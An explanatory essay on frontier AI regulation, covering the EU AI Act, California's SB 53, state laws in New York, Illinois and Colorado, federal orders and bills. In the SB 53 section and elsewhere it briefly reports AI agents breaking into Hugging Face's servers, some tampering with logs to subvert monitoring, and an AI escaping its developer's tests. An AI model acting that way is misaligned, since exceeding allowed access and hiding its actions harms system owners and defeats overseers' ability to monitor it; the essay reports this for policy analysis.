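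A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that built a hiring program on someone else's model would have had to document training data it had never seen, while the model's developer might have had no duties. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the member states' governments suggested applying some of the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that people might use in a high-risk way. Almost every general-purpose system fits that description. In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for the underlying models, whatever people used them for.

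France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when negotiations were nearly over. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Perault took the same position in his essay 14 months later. The three countries wanted developers to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, under codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, had lobbied against strict rules on models.

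Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act became law in 2024 with both layers. The three governments failed to prevent binding rules but got much else that they wanted. Developers of most models have light duties, similar to providing a model card. The heavy duties apply only to the largest models, and developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

The drafters started with a law on uses and had no stake in defending rules on development. They added rules on models because they could not otherwise divide the work sensibly between a developer and the thousands of companies that build on its model. This doesn't prove that rules on models are wise, since legislators may simply have been alarmed by ChatGPT.

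### What the Commission can now enforce

Every developer that markets a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also keep technical documents for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from these last two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

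The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on factors such as its abilities and how many businesses use it. The developer of a designated model must test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

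These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the rules on high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to apply in August 2026. Technical standards were late, and an amending law that took effect in July postponed the rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The bans on particular practices have applied since February 2025. The EU will therefore be able to enforce its rules on models 16 months before most of its rules on uses begin to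 apply. This gap is probably due partly to the number of businesses involved, since standards for high-risk uses must work for hospitals, banks and schools, whereas the heaviest duties on models apply to a handful of developers.

### California's veto and second attempt

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have regulated development more strictly than any American law now does. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill* quotes its requirement that developers have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they start training a model. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supplied the computing power and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

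Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to the bill's trigger on two grounds. First, a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for the most basic functions.

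Newsom's second objection is the use-based argument, but he did not draw Perault's conclusion from it. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and must adopt safety protocols. His two objections also call for different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law needs to cover more developers, whereas a law that took the setting into account would exempt many uses of large models.

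Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same basic threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of where a system is deployed. The main change was in the duties, which mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing about danger and don't include building a shutdown switch. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. Newsom evidently minded the trigger less once the duties were lighter.

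### What SB 53 requires

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
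- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. Legislators thus included a simple test of marginal risk in a law on development, although Perault and his colleagues treat uncertainty about marginal risk as a reason to wait.

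Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The count of training operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't mention the operations an older model used to generate training data.

SB 53 also covers models that a large developer uses internally. The developer's framework must address the risk that such a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of such risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records law.

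A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents killed or injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face's servers. The break-in might still have counted under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, because some of the agents tried to tamper with logs. But that part excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, and the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI would have had grounds to dispute whether it applied.

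Another weakness is that each company largely writes its own rules. It decides which capabilities it considers dangerous and what to do about them, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. But this approach also means officials don't have to set technical standards they don't yet understand, and the risk that they would have to was a16z's best argument against regulating early. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

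### New York, Illinois and Utah

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act originally had different thresholds, but a revision signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write detailed rules. New York could therefore tighten some requirements without a new statute.

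Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* highlights the law's yearly audit, for which a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor to check that it complies. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit partly addresses the problem of companies writing their own rules, because an outsider checks whether they did what they promised, but those promises may still be weak.

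Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, defended it by comparing AI with cars, electricity and air travel. Capitol News Illinois quotes him saying that government neither banned those technologies nor took "a hands-off approach". Perault argues the opposite, using hammers and computers as examples, but the history of electrical transformers supports Didech on this point.

In practice, the three laws apply to a developer's business nationwide, because a company is unlikely to train one frontier model for Illinois and another for Ohio. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have created a de facto national standard. That weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety, but it also makes it fair to complain that legislators in three states are setting rules for the whole country.

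The trend has limits. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill with the same 10^26 threshold, cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Colorado's law on uses

Colorado tried to regulate AI by use in its 2024 AI Act, which covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Businesses using such a system would have had to assess its impact and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The system's developer would have had to take similar care and give those businesses information about the system. The Texas bill HB 1709 closely resembled Colorado's law.

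The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued to block it. On 14 May, before any court had ruled or the Act had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, saying the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

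Colorado's law, the most ambitious American law on AI uses, lost most of its substance before it took effect, while SB 53, California's law on frontier development, took effect on schedule. Regulating use is not necessarily easier politically than regulating development. A law like Colorado's places duties on many ordinary employers and lenders, all of whom can complain to their legislators. SB 53 places its main duties on a few very large companies, several of which already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But Colorado's experience is little help in judging which kind of law would do more good, because neither its original Act nor a strict law on development has been tried.

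### Federal orders

Federal policy has consisted largely of attempts to stop states from regulating AI. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim, a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" ones.

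An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration used a legislative framework published in March 2026 to ask Congress for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. As of late November, no court had settled the matter.

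The administration has preferred voluntary measures to govern AI development. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a process through which frontier developers can share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord applies to the whole company, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can sue or fine a company for ignoring either measure.

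### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the idea. The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. A Republican co-sponsor cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's tests that week in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte).

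The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Registration, safety framework, yearly audit |
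| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

This combines the two triggers that scholars have treated as competing alternatives. A developer first has to train a large enough model, and its finances then determine how much it must do. The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed but is easier to meet, because $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year.

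The bill goes further than the state laws. Officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the outside organisations would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard would be hard to apply because there is no agreed method for weighing faster drug research against a small chance of disaster.

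The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could go to court. These limits resemble the safeguards the encryption export rules lacked, so the power would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

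As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would leave state rules on deployers and users alone. Development and use would then both be regulated, but by different levels of government. Courts would still have to decide where development ends and use begins when a company like OpenAI does both.

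After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and pending bills lapse anyway when the new Congress meets in January. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) confirms that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

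### Bans, kill switches and lawsuits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much harsher rules in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could be dissolved, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

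The ban depends on what a model can do, which a developer may learn only after training it, when the crime would already be complete. The definition is also broad. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the ability to enter secured computer systems without permission among the definition's criteria. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy test seem to meet that criterion, although few people would call them superintelligent. A court would need to know how many of the criteria a system must meet.

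Other bills fall between these extremes. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, which would revive part of SB 1047. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. These two come closest to what use-only advocates say they want, which is a targeted remedy for unintended break-ins, a gap in current hacking law. But they would make developers liable as well as users, and a16z has tried to limit developer liability.

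### How a16z and OpenAI have moved

a16z now accepts some federal rules on models. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses, but it also asks lawmakers to consider making developers of base models publish "AI model facts", similar to the nutrition label on food. The facts would include who built the model, when they released it, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt.

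This rule applies to development and is very close to what California's SB 53 already requires of every frontier developer. The basic report SB 53 requires also covers the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The remaining disagreement is over the rest of SB 53, especially the duty of large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report the results.

a16z comes part of the way on catastrophic risk too. It suggests that a federal technical office could test models for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control, so that policy rests on evidence. Yet the roadmap also claims that AI adds no new risk in cybersecurity because it helps attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, since both sides can improve while one gains more, and a hospital with no security staff may gain very little. It is the kind of question the proposed office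 would have to measure.

The roadmap calls for Congress to lead on regulating model development and for states to police harmful uses. This is a noticeable change in emphasis from Perault's 2025 essay, though the firm hopes Congress will use its authority sparingly.

OpenAI has gone back and forth on regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate panel that a new agency should license the most capable models. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and protection from state laws. In September 2026, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national safety rules. By then it had admitted the Hugging Face breach and had good reason to want to look responsible. A single national rule might also suit it better than several state ones. Still, a leading developer asking for binding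 rules makes it harder to argue that all such rules would be unworkable.

### What none of these laws requires

No law in force or about to take effect in the EU or the American states requires a licence to train a model or a regulator's approval to release a general-purpose one. The nearest equivalents to a licence are the notice that developers must send the European Commission and the disclosure statement in New York, but neither lets an official refuse permission in advance. China comes closer, because companies there must generally pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public, but its rules exempt developers that don't offer it to the public.

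The American state laws also set no maximum level of danger. A developer in California could find that its model is excellent at designing weapons, publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway, if its own framework allowed it. The EU's Act is stricter on paper. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission withdraw a model, but the Commission has had that power only since August 2026.
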